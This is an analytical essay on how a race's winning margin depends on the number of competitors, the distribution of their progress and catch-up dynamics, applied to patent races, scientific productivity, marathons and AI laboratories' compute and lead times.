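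The relative lead is the fastest speed divided by the second fastest, minus 1. As with power-law progress, its distribution doesn't depend on N. With α = 2, the median relative lead is 41 per cent. If the slowest possible competitor would take ten years, the winner in a field of five finishes in 3.7 years on average, with an average lead of 1.8 years. In a field of 100, both averages shrink in the same proportion, to 10.6 months and 5.3 months.

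The average lead divided by the average winning time is 1/α, or 50 per cent here. The average relative lead is 1/(α − 1), or 100 per cent, which is higher because a few races with a runaway winner pull it up. Anyone comparing races of different lengths needs to know which of the two a quoted figure is.

With other distributions of speed, the relative lead shrinks as competitors join. If speeds are lognormal with a log-spread of 0.5, the typical relative lead is about 40 per cent with five competitors and 20 per cent with 100. If speeds are uniform from zero up to a maximum, it is roughly 1/(N − 1) with N competitors, or about 25 per cent with five and 1 per cent with 100.

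A sudden breakthrough can be described as an extreme variation in speed. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) models a competitor's finishing time as 1 divided by the product of its effort and a luck factor. If the logarithm of the luck factor follows a Gumbel distribution, the finishing times are exponential and the implied speeds have a power-law tail with α = 1, which matches the single-step case, k = 1.

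Real competitors don't work at constant speeds, and when everyone is speeding up, differences in resources produce smaller differences in finishing time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI laboratories during a period when AI systems increasingly do the research. In its illustrative scenario, a laboratory that puts half its computing power into this research takes 18 months to get through the period, while one that puts in a quarter takes 22.1 months.

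If speed were proportional to computing power, the second laboratory would take 36 months. Gan assumes that research speed grows only with the square root of computing power, which reduces the time to 25.5 months. The laboratory's total computing power also doubles every six months, which shortens the time further because more is available for its later work. Under these assumptions, a twofold difference in resources produces a relative lead of 23 per cent. The square root also makes the tail thinner. If computing power follows a power law with α = 2, research speed follows one with α = 4, and the median relative lead at constant speeds falls from 41 to 19 per cent.

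### Patent races

Economists have modelled races with random finishing times since the 1970s, usually as contests for a patent. In Loury (1979), *Market Structure And Innovation*, identical companies each invest up front and finish after a random, exponentially distributed time. A larger investment shortens the average time. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) calls this framework one of the standard ways to depict competition in research and development.

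In such a model, competitors choose θ, so a newcomer affects the lead by changing how much everyone spends as well as by raising N. Loury found that each competitor invests less when it has more rivals, but that the first completion still comes sooner. The expected lead equals the expected winning time multiplied by N/(N − 1). Both factors fall as N rises, so the expected lead shrinks too.

*Market Structure And Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) reformulates Loury's model so that competitors pay for research continuously until somebody wins. Each competitor then spends more as rivals join, so θ falls and the lead shrinks faster than the simple formula suggests. With θ fixed at ten years, going from five competitors to ten cuts the expected lead from 2.5 years to 1.1. If the added rivalry also shortened θ to eight years, the lead would be 0.9 years.

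In *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, Reinganum (1982) let spending vary over time and made success depend on accumulated knowledge. Adding rivals increased effort if patent protection was perfect, but could reduce it if imitators also earned a reward. Reinganum chose the exponential distribution partly for convenience and partly because it represents extreme uncertainty, in which each further piece of knowledge is equally likely to bring success.

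Most of these models stop at the first finish, so getting a lead time from them requires an extra assumption. Reinganum treats imitation as free and immediate, which would leave the winner with no lead. A patent could have the opposite effect by stopping the runner-up from ever using the invention. The formula θ/(N − 1) applies when the losers carry on independently at their old pace. *Distributional Competition* (2026) allows infinite breakthrough times, which means a competitor may never finish. If there is any chance that none of the losers ever finishes, the expected lead is infinite and the median is more useful.

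*Distributional Competition* also points out that a company values the whole patent prize, while a planner acting for society values only how much sooner the company delivers the invention than its rivals would have. For the winner, that is the lead time. In the five-competitor race with one breakthrough, the winner delivers the invention an average of 2.5 years sooner than its rivals would have. Removing a random competitor before the race would delay the invention by only half a year on average, because that competitor would have won only one time in five.

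In the memoryless models, nobody is ahead until someone finishes. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest isn't really a race, since "no firm can ever pull ahead". Grossman and Shapiro (1985) made the same complaint in *Dynamic R&D Competition*. The eventual winner can have an expected lead time of 2.5 years and still have no advantage the day before it finishes. Someone watching the competitors' progress would get no warning of who was about to win, or by how much.

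Later models divided the work into stages, so that one competitor could again be ahead of another during the race. Grossman and Shapiro used two stages of equal difficulty, each with an exponential completion time. If two competitors work at the same constant rate, the first to complete stage one wins three times out of four, because the other has to complete two stages before the leader completes one. Those odds change if effort depends on position, as in *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), where the leader works harder. *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2025) still uses the two-stage design, but one contestant starts with the first of the two breakthroughs already made.

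Dividing the work into stages still leaves each step memoryless. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) drops that assumption and lets a competitor's chance of success at any moment depend on its stock of past research as well as its current spending. Suppose spending is constant and the chance of success is proportional to the stock alone. The chance per year then grows in proportion to t, and the probability of having finished by an early time t grows as t². This gives k = 2 and a lead of about half the winning time in a large field, even without identifiable milestones. If competitors also forget, as the model allows, their stock of knowledge levels off and their chance of success becomes constant, so the race is memoryless again for a competitor that has been working for a long time.

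## Which distribution describes technology development, and what if competitors are unequal?

Every distribution so far has been an assumption. Choosing between them means asking what makes one competitor's result differ from another's.

The sum of many small, independent contributions tends towards a normal distribution. A laboratory's progress over a year might be the sum of several hundred minor improvements, each adding about the same amount whether or not the others worked. Ordinary jobs seem to roughly fit this pattern. According to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), the top tenth of workers in many regular jobs produce about a quarter of all output, and the top hundredth produce 3 to 4 per cent. If output were exponentially distributed, those shares would be 33 and 5.6 per cent. The tail therefore looks thinner than exponential, so extra competitors should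 narrow the winner's margin.

### Multiplied advantages

Research output varies much more. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others, and that the logarithm of the publication rate looked normally distributed. This makes the rate itself lognormal, as we would expect if it is the product of many factors.

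*William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* describes one of Shockley's explanations, in which a scientist has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper, from thinking of a good problem to making the changes a journal asks for. The publication rate is proportional to the product of the chances of clearing each hurdle, so someone who is 50 per cent better than average at every one publishes 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much.

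Eight independent hurdles produce a lognormal distribution with a log-spread of 1 if a scientist one standard deviation above the median at any hurdle is about 42 per cent better at it than the median scientist. For this distribution, the expected margin grew by half when the number of competitors rose from two to ten.

But a laboratory employs many people, and adding up their work evens out their differences. With a log-spread of 1, the expected margin between two individual researchers is slightly more than the average researcher's output. If two laboratories each hired 100 such researchers at random, the standard deviation of a laboratory's total would be 13 per cent of the average total, and the better laboratory would lead by about 15 per cent. So heavy tails among researchers don't imply heavy tails among laboratories. Laboratories could still have them if one hired most of the best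 researchers, or if a single person's idea decided the race.

### Lotka's chemists

In 1926 Alfred Lotka proposed a distribution with a heavier tail than Shockley's. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) describes how he counted the entries for 6,891 chemists whose surnames began with A or B in a ten-year index of *Chemical Abstracts*, and for 1,325 physicists in a history of physics. The number of scientists with n papers fell roughly as 1/n². About 58 per cent of the chemists had a single paper, while the most prolific, the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden, had 346.

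Lotka's exponent of about 2 describes the share of authors with exactly n papers. The exponent for the share with more than n papers is one lower, so α in the power-law formula is about 1. The expected margin becomes infinite at around that value. Lotka's own estimate for the chemists is equivalent to α = 0.89, which is low enough to make the expected margin infinite.

That conclusion depends on the far tail, which Lotka left out of the fit. For chemists, he fitted the line only to those with up to 30 papers, although the more prolific ones accounted for 17 per cent of all the entries. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, refitted the full data and found that a power law with an exponential cutoff fitted significantly better than a pure power law. The cutoff is an extra factor, here e^(−n/58) for n papers, that eventually thins the tail faster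 than any power law.

The cutoff makes the expected margin finite. On Smolinsky's figures, it would be roughly 20 papers among 100 chemists and 40 among 7,000. It could never exceed 58, because the tail is nearly exponential at high paper counts. Neither curve fits the most prolific chemists well. The pure power law predicts about 15 chemists with at least 346 papers, Abderhalden's total, while the version with a cutoff gives a 1 per cent chance of even one. Lotka credited joint papers to the senior author alone, so Abderhalden's total includes other people's work.

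Zener (1970), in *Statistical Theories of Success*, also found that the most productive chemists produced less than either a power law or a lognormal predicts. Zener instead modelled productivity as the product of several independent factors, each uniformly distributed between zero and a ceiling. Three factors, which Zener called curiosity, intellectual tools and drive, fitted Shockley's data, and eight fitted Lotka's. Zener chose the number of factors to suit each dataset, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, but it is plausible that every ability has a limit.

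A technology can have a hard limit and still give the winner an expected margin that is nearly the same for any realistic number of competitors. This can happen when the score is a product of several bounded factors. With one uniform factor, going from two competitors to ten cuts the expected margin by 73 per cent. With three such factors multiplied together, the expected margin is about 15 per cent of the highest possible score for two, five or ten competitors, and falls to 9 per cent with 100.

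A broader comparison also favours moderate tails. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, tested seven distributions on 229 samples of individual output, covering about 625,000 people from film directors to grocery checkers. An exponential or a power law with an exponential cutoff fit best in 75 per cent of the samples. They attribute this to people producing at different steady rates, without early success multiplying later success. If technology developers had exponential tails too, the leader's margin would be about the same with five competitors as with 50.

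### Compounding money and computing power

A power law can arise without any differences in ability, entirely from early luck that compounds. *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (Price, 1976) models the tendency of success to breed success with a set of identical urns, each starting with one red ball and one black. Drawing a red ball is a success and adds another red ball to the urn. Drawing a black ball ends that urn's run. The chance of success is 1/2 on the first draw, 2/3 on the next and 3/4 on the one after, so the chance of at least n successes is 1/(n + 1), which is a power law with α = 1.

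Price also derived power laws for a growing population in which each person's chance of getting the next success is proportional to their past successes. This derivation needs a steady supply of newcomers. If a fixed group starts together and each member grows by a random percentage every year, the distribution is closer to lognormal. The two distributions are easy to confuse in data, and *Leaky Pipelines* warns that researchers who report a power law often haven't compared it carefully with a lognormal.

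Money plausibly compounds. Zener showed that entrepreneurs who repeatedly gamble a constant fraction of their capital, and spend another constant fraction, end up with fortunes that follow a power law. High incomes in the United States in 1918 followed a power law with α of about 5/3. If research budgets followed the same power law, the expected gap between the two largest would be 60 per cent of the expected largest budget, however many competitors there were.

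The most important thing AI developers buy is computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each developer used in December 2025, counting all its chips and converting them to the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Gap to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 160,000 |
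| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 393,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 194,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 381,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | – |

These figures don't look like a power law. OpenAI's estimated lead over Google DeepMind is only 10 per cent, and less than half the gap between Google DeepMind and Anthropic. An exponential or power-law tail would make the top gap at least twice the next gap on average. But one set of five uncertain figures isn't enough to rule out a power law. Even under a power law with α = 2, the leader is within 10 per cent of the runner-up about one time in six, and the intervals are wide enough that Google DeepMind could be well ahead.

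The growth in the totals shows signs of compounding. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how revenue and investment allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to expand faster than the world's total stock of AI chips, which tripled in 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

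Compounding doesn't always favour the leader. Epoch AI thought Anthropic was probably growing faster than OpenAI, despite having much less computing power. Developers can also trade computing power. Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI, which on the December figures would bring Anthropic close to Google DeepMind and leave SpaceXAI with half of what it had. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five large technology companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use, so ownership can become more concentrated even if use does not.

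A lead in computing power can also produce a smaller lead in progress. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's model, 10 per cent more computing power makes research only about 5 per cent faster.

### Fixed windows and single breakthroughs

Uniform finishing times can arise when something outside the competitors' control determines when each can start. Suppose five laboratories need a new type of chip, each receives it on a random day during the same twelve months, and all take equally long to finish once they have it. Their finishing times are then uniform over twelve months, and the expected lead is two months.

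The wait for a single breakthrough follows an exponential distribution if the chance of success in the next year doesn't depend on how long people have already waited. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, looked for this pattern in 144 conjectures listed on Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had resolved 60 by January 2012. After dropping waits of less than 20 years, they found that an exponential distribution with an average of 100 years fitted reasonably well.

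A lognormal distribution with a median of 67 years fitted about equally well, and there are other reasons for caution. The list probably omits many conjectures that took only a few years or decades to prove. The number of mathematicians also grew over the period, and each wait measures how long the whole profession took to prove a conjecture, not how long one competitor would take.

The choice between the exponential and lognormal distributions hardly affects the expected lead when there are few competitors. If five competitors each drew a finishing time from the distribution, the expected lead would be 25 years for the exponential and 24 for the lognormal. With 100 competitors, it would be 1.0 years for the exponential and 1.7 for the lognormal.

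### A test with marathon runners

Large marathons allow a more direct test, because they record every finishing time and take place every year. Sabhapandit and colleagues used 46 races. They had complete results for Boston, Chicago and New York from 2000 to 2007, where the average field ranged from about 17,000 to 34,000 runners. For the other 22 races, in Berlin, Fukuoka, London and Paris, they had the first 100 places.

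They assumed that all the runners in a race draw their times independently from the same distribution. If that distribution thins out very quickly towards the fastest possible time, the gap behind the runner in place k should be proportional to 1/k. The gap between first and second should then be about ten times the gap between tenth and eleventh.

The rule worked well beyond about 20th place, where the gaps shrank roughly as 1/k as the faster runners gave way to the main pack. It failed among the first ten finishers, whose average gaps of 20 to 60 seconds showed no clear trend. The winner's average lead was no larger than the gaps between the runners just behind, and in the American races the largest average gap came between fifth and sixth place.

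A uniform distribution produces gaps of equal average length. If twenty runners' times were uniformly distributed over a 14-minute window, consecutive finishers would be 40 seconds apart on average, whatever their place. The recorded times show a similar pattern, with a nearly constant density of finishers below two and a half hours.

Sabhapandit and colleagues attribute the flattening to an excess of elite runners. Runners fast enough to win can earn appearance money and get good coaching and medical care, which help them stay fast. Runners who finish in two and a quarter to two and a half hours are very talented but usually have to fit training around a job. The Boston Marathon has a shortage of men in that range.

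According to a curve fitted roughly to the whole field, the best of 30,000 runners would finish in about three hours, almost an hour slower than the real winners. The paper warns against taking the curve's parameters too seriously, but no small adjustment would close that gap. The elite runners are effectively a separate population, and the winner's lead depends on how many of them enter and hardly at all on the other 30,000.

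This qualifies Galton's advice to count the "virtual" competitors who stayed at home. The advice holds if everyone in the larger group had the same chances, but if the front-runners have support that others lack, only competitors with that support should be counted. AI development resembles the marathon in this respect, since investors and chip suppliers favour developers who are already near the front. This favouritism would tend to crowd the front of the race, though the marathon results alone aren't enough to establish that it does.

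### Luck that competitors share

Luck that adds equally to every competitor's progress doesn't change the winner's lead, just as a hot day that slows every marathon runner by five minutes doesn't change the gaps between them.

The factor √(1 − ρ) for correlated normal competitors arises for the same reason. The competitors share a fraction ρ of the variance, and only the rest affects the margin. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the margin to 32 per cent of its value for independent competitors, which is as large a reduction as going from two independent competitors to 100.

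Shared luck that multiplies everyone's progress has a different effect. If better chips double every competitor's speed from the start, the margin on a given date doubles, the lead time halves, and the relative lead stays the same.

Competitors who draw on a limited supply can be negatively correlated, because what one takes is unavailable to the others. Epoch AI thinks purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause of a 30 per cent rise in the price of renting AI chips in 2026, which made them more expensive for everyone else. When the correlation ρ is negative, the factor √(1 − ρ) is greater than one. The lowest correlation that N competitors can all have with each other is −1/(N − 1), so scarcity could widen the margin by at most 41 per cent with two competitors and 12 per cent with five.

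### Favourites and weak rivals

So far, no competitor has had an advantage. Suppose instead that one favourite's expected progress is five standard deviations (5σ) above that of its rivals, and that everyone's progress is normally distributed. Against four rivals, the favourite leads by 4.0σ on average, because the best of the four is usually about 1σ above their expected progress. Against 100 rivals, it leads by 2.5σ. But if a second competitor has the same advantage, the winner's expected lead falls to 1.1σ, whether there are four weaker rivals or 100.

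A single serious rival can therefore narrow the margin more than a hundred weak ones can. The number of weak rivals matters even less if there is a limit to how far they can get. A favourite at 150 is at least 50 ahead of rivals who can't get beyond 100, however many there are.

Weak rivals matter more when success depends on one breakthrough. Suppose a favourite would take two years on average, four rivals would take 20 years each, and all the times are exponentially distributed. The expected lead is 4.0 years. Doubling the number of weak rivals to eight cuts it to 1.9 years, because the runner-up is usually the luckiest of them. Adding a competitor as fast as the favourite, instead of four more weak ones, would cut the lead to 1.3 years.

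Heavy-tailed progress also gives weak rivals a chance. If a weak rival's progress follows a power law with the same α as a strong competitor's but is typically one fifth as large, the weak rival's probability of reaching any high level is (1/5)^α times the strong competitor's. With α = 2, this factor is 1/25, so 25 weak rivals together are as likely to produce a runaway leader as one strong competitor. We therefore need to know how far behind the weak rivals are and how often they make large jumps to count the serious competitors.

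### Two blocs

Sometimes the competitors belong to rival blocs, such as companies in two countries. The lead that matters to a government may then be the gap between the blocs' best competitors. Suppose one bloc's competitors have reached 90, 84 and 60, and the other's have reached 70, 55 and 40. The leader is only 6 ahead of the runner-up, which is in the same bloc, but 20 ahead of the other bloc's best competitor.

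The gap between blocs cannot be smaller than the gap between the top two competitors overall. With three evenly matched competitors in each bloc, the runner-up is in the other bloc three times out of five, so the two gaps are equal in those cases. Three times out of ten, the other bloc's best competitor is in third place, and one time in ten it is in fourth. On average, the gap between blocs therefore includes all of the gap between first and second place, 40 per cent of the gap between second and third, and 10 per cent of the gap between third and fourth.

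| Distribution of progress | Unit | Top two of six | Best of each bloc | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | width of the interval | 0.14 | 0.21 | 50% |
| Normal | standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.84 | 35% |
| Exponential | mean | 1.00 | 1.23 | 23% |
| Power law, α = 2 | minimum | 2.22 | 2.47 | 11% |

The difference is smallest for the power law because most of the distance is between the leader and everyone else.

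Luck that affects a whole bloc, such as a change in national policy, changes the gaps between blocs but not the gaps within them. If each bloc in the normal case also has its own random advantage, with a standard deviation equal to that of an individual competitor, the expected gap between blocs rises from 0.84σ to about 1.4σ. The gap between the top two competitors changes much less, because the runner-up is then more often in the leader's bloc.

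*Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* (Poleg, 2026) finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier AI models. All five developers in Epoch AI's comparison belong to American companies. OpenAI's 10 per cent lead over Google DeepMind is therefore a gap within one bloc, and the gap between the United States and China could be much larger.

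## Does a lead grow or shrink while the race is under way?

The models so far gave each competitor a single random result. A real race lasts for months or years, and each month's progress adds to what came before. The leader pulls away only if its luck and advantages build up faster than its rivals can copy them.

### Random walks

Suppose two laboratories each advance by an average of 10 units a month, with a monthly standard deviation of 5 units. Progress is independent from month to month and between laboratories, so each laboratory follows a random walk with drift.

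The variances of independent amounts add up, so after t months each laboratory's total has a standard deviation of 5√t. The totals are close to normally distributed, so the expected margin between two laboratories is 1.13 times that standard deviation, or about 20 units after one year and 39 after four.

When the time quadruples, the margin doubles, but it shrinks from 16 to 8 per cent as a share of each laboratory's average progress. If the laboratories instead moved at different constant speeds, the margin would quadruple. A lasting advantage therefore matters much more in a long race than a few lucky months.

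Nothing in a random walk pulls competitors back together. If one laboratory is 20 units ahead today, the best forecast is that it will be 20 units ahead next year. Accidental leads therefore tend to persist. In three races out of four, the laboratory in front after two years is still in front after four years, even though it has no underlying advantage.

A laboratory's reputation may depend on its best result so far. Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Randon-Furling (2016), in *Maxima of Two Random Walks*, studied how often the lead changes on this measure. The average number of changes grows with the length of the race, t, as (1/π) ln t, so making the race ten times as long adds only about 0.7 of a change. The chance that the lead never changes falls as t^(−1/4), so the race must last 16 times as long to halve that chance.

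Their walkers make no progress on average and are often far behind their own records. Steady progress keeps a laboratory close to its record, and the chance that the lead has never changed hands then falls roughly as t^(−1/2). Even then, the race must run four times as long for that chance to halve.

### The rat race

Competitors may also adjust their efforts to the size of the gap. *A Toy Model of the Rat Race*, by ben-Avraham, Majumdar and Redner, gives a simple model of this. At each step, a randomly chosen competitor of the two moves. If the gap is g, the leader advances by a distance between 0 and g, and the laggard by a distance between 0 and mg, where m is the catch-up factor. All distances within each range are equally likely.

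The laggard can take the lead only if m is greater than 1. Each of its moves then takes the lead with probability 1 − 1/m, which is one half when m = 2.

When the leader moves, it adds g/2 to the gap on average. If m is below 1, the laggard removes only mg/2 on average when it moves, so the average gap grows. If m is between 1 and 2, the average gap shrinks. If m is above 2, the laggard often passes the leader by so much that the average gap grows again.

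Each move multiplies the gap by a random factor, so a few enormous gaps dominate the average and make it misleading. When m = 0.8, the average gap grows by 5 per cent per move, but the typical gap shrinks by about 10 per cent. After 50 moves, the average gap is about 11 times the starting gap, and the typical gap is about a two-hundredth of the starting gap. The typical gap shrinks whenever m is between about 0.60 and 3.39, as ben-Avraham and colleagues found. In their simulations with six competitors, the range was about 0.4 to 1.6. Above 1.6, long periods of near standstill alternated with bursts of progress and changes of leader.

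The model describes technology development poorly in one respect. In the model, both competitors stop moving when the gap closes, whereas two laboratories that were level would continue their research.

We can fix this by returning to the random walks and letting the laggard close a fraction c of the gap each month by learning from the leader. The gap then stops growing and settles around an average of

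expected margin = 1.13 × s / √(1 − (1 − c)²)

where s is the standard deviation of a laboratory's monthly progress, which is 5 units here. If the laggard closes a tenth of the gap each month, the average margin settles at about 13 units, or 1.3 months of work. It is 18 units if the laggard closes a twentieth and 9 units if it closes a fifth. So even slow copying eventually stops two evenly matched competitors from drifting apart, but copying four times as fast only halves the gap.

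### How rivals catch up

Knowledge can spill over to rivals in many ways. A laboratory may publish a discovery, or sell a product that reveals how it works. Its staff may move to a competitor or simply talk. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, points out that many of the secrets behind better AI algorithms are simple enough to pass on in conversation. In its scenario, employees of the leading company share houses with people from rival companies.

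AI developers can also copy a rival through distillation, which means training their own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Anthropic thinks that disrupting Chinese distillation of American models, along with other steps, would give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. Anthropic has a commercial interest in preventing others from copying its models, but distillation is a plausible way for a follower to save time. Imitation alone can at most help a follower catch up, so the follower needs its own discoveries to overtake the leader.

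Success can also slow the leader down. In spring 2026, benn suggested in *Leaderbored* that an AI company with the best model attracts so many customers that it has to use its scarce computers to serve them. Its rivals, with fewer customers, can use more of their computers to train the next model. This would help explain why the lead seemed to pass from OpenAI to Google, then to Anthropic and back to OpenAI. As benn acknowledges, this explanation leaves out a lot, including researchers, data and the difficulty of switching computers between tasks. Customers also bring in revenue, which buys more computers later.

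### Diminishing returns to computing power

The leader's advantage may also shrink because extra computing power achieves less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer whose budget grows about 3.6-fold every year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For a model trained with C units of computation,

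loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computing power reduces the loss below 1.7. Cheaper hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each unit of their computation 2.8 times as effective.

The developers start level. The gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the richer developer is spending about 70 times as much. After ten years it is spending more than 300,000 times as much, but the gap has fallen to 0.09.

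However, the lead time in this model keeps growing. The richer developer's effective computation grows 14-fold a year, and the meek developer's grows about fourfold. The meek developer therefore needs 19.3 years to reach the loss that the richer one reaches in ten. Its lag is 3.1 years when the gap in loss peaks and 9.3 years when that gap has more than halved. Poorer developers may end up with models almost as good as the best, yet reach any given loss many years later.

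The result also depends on spillovers, because in the model, the meek developer gets every improvement in algorithms immediately. If that developer got only the cheaper hardware, the gap in loss would peak at 0.55 and still be 0.49 after ten years.

If one of two rich competitors always has twice the effective computation of the other, and both increase their computation 14-fold a year, the gap in loss shrinks by a third every year, but the lead time stays at just over three months.

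A small gap in loss may also correspond to a large gap in ability. Very little text depends on elementary arithmetic, so learning arithmetic barely reduces the loss. When two AI systems compete, a slight advantage may be enough to win nearly every time. Gundlach and colleagues discuss both problems. They are also unsure whether their model applies to systems that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, since such systems aren't limited to imitating human text.

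Their evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (word fragments) to run had nearly caught up with the best models at any price. When they instead compared models by training cost, using the number of parameters as a rough substitute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing, but they called the data inconclusive.

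### Hoarded discoveries

A leader can slow its rivals' progress by keeping its discoveries secret. This was central to Kokotajlo's (2019) argument that one AI project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI progress is gradual.

In his view, a country with a 30-year technological lead during the industrial era could have taken over the world. He assumed that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times as fast, which gives his range of four months to three years. He put the chance that some project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 per cent or more.

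Kokotajlo used a toy model to answer the common objection that a project could get that far ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project makes discoveries at its own rate and decides whether to publish them. Every project can use all the published discoveries plus its own private ones.

Suppose the leader makes 50 discoveries a year and the runner-up makes 40, and both keep theirs secret. The rest of the world makes 1,000 a year in total and publishes them all. After three years, the leader can use 3,150 discoveries and the runner-up 3,120. The leader is ahead of everyone and its margin is growing, although it makes less than 5 per cent of the world's discoveries. If having more discoveries also helps a project make new ones, the margin grows faster.

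The argument requires secrets to stay secret long enough. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly as research sped up, because companies would still consist of people. He noted that even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four more years to build a bomb. England failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo thought whole economies leak much more than single companies.

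Another objection is that the other competitors could form a coalition and share their research. Kokotajlo replied that this would be harder than sharing goods through trade, because AI research depends on a small number of talented people talking face to face. A successful coalition would also count as a project, and could gain the decisive advantage itself. That answers the claim that nobody could pull ahead, but a broad coalition would worry most people much less than a single company would.

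### Reinvested revenue

Income can also turn a small lead into a larger one. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, his 2021 review of his own argument, Kokotajlo lists several ways this could happen. A project known to be in front attracts staff and investors more easily, and more users give it more data. A large company may also lobby for regulations that make it harder for others to compete.

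Reinvestment widens the lead in time only if the leader's budget grows at a higher percentage rate than its rival's. Suppose two developers have research budgets of $12 billion and $10 billion, and both budgets triple every year. The dollar gap triples too, but the smaller budget is always two months behind the larger one. If the larger budget grows 3.5-fold a year instead, the lag increases to more than five months after two years.

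The lag in research could grow by less if some of the money goes to repeating others' published work, or if returns diminish as they do in the "meek" model.

### Accelerating progress

The constant two-month lag is an example of a general rule. If each competitor's speed depends only on how far it has got, the runner-up follows the leader's path at a later date. The lead, measured in time, stays the same whether progress is steady, exponential or faster still. Kokotajlo's review compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one starting three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind.

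This rule holds when every project keeps all its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo overlooked the case where most of a project's new ideas come from public research. In the car comparison, most of the acceleration would then come from a strong wind blowing on both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks greatly.

Suppose the leader is 300 ideas ahead, and public research now provides 900 new ideas a year. The runner-up can match the leader's current total in four months. If the leader also makes 100 private discoveries a year, and the runner-up makes none, the leader would still need 24 years to build a three-year lead.

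Kokotajlo still didn't rule out a decisive advantage. He thought a company would probably need no more than 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. That figure is a guess at the quantity that matters in his model, the leader's share of all relevant progress.

A lead that stays the same length can still become more dangerous as progress accelerates. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considers two laboratories a year apart. He uses a rule of thumb from his colleague Tom Davidson, who thinks AI systems doing AI research might produce about five years of progress in one year before progress levels off.

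The table gives each laboratory's position in years of progress at the old pace. It assumes that the rival goes through the same burst a year later and that the old pace resumes after each burst.

| Date | Leader | Rival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the leader's burst | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| One year later | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Two years later | 16 | 15 | 1 |

The rival is always one year behind, but the margin grows to five times its original size and then shrinks again. Ord worries that a margin this large would encourage racing and concentrate power in the leading laboratory. In this example the margin is unusually large for only about a year, so the danger depends on whether the leader can do something in that time that its rival can't undo.

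Ord thinks such an explosion is credible but unlikely. AI research requires more than programming and simple experiments, and he sees little evidence that AI can make the strategic decisions or find the new ideas that major breakthroughs may need. Even instant programming might not bring advanced AI much closer. He would find an explosion quite plausible if AI could replace every human researcher. Even then, progress might only slow down as it approached a limit or as the systems became too complex to improve easily.

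AI already does some of the work of developing AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that automation will soon increase each leading American laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Neither figure measures the speed of research. Even in *AI 2027*, which expects very fast progress, 200,000 copies of a superhuman coding system speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because other parts of the research hold it back.

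### Will the gaps between laboratories widen?

*AI 2027* describes a race in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Its best AI systems speed up its work on algorithms by 50 per cent in early 2026, tenfold by June 2027 and 25-fold by August. A Chinese competitor is two months behind at that point and has a tenfold speed-up, and the scenario describes the gap as "more likely to lengthen than shorten".

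OpenBrain's lead grows in the scenario because its competitor has only half as much computing power, faces tighter controls on chip exports and has lost its last spy inside OpenBrain. The difference in August between OpenBrain's 25-fold speed-up and the competitor's tenfold speed-up would not make the lead grow on its own. OpenBrain had a tenfold speed-up in June, so the competitor is two months behind. With the same resources, it could reach 25-fold by October and still be two months behind.

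Critics of the scenario object that the leading companies are much closer together than this and will stay close through staff moves, publications and casual conversation. OpenAI once had a clear lead and lost it. The gap between countries has also narrowed. Fortune (2026) reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model on Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, fell from over 300 points in May 2023 to 39 in March 2026.

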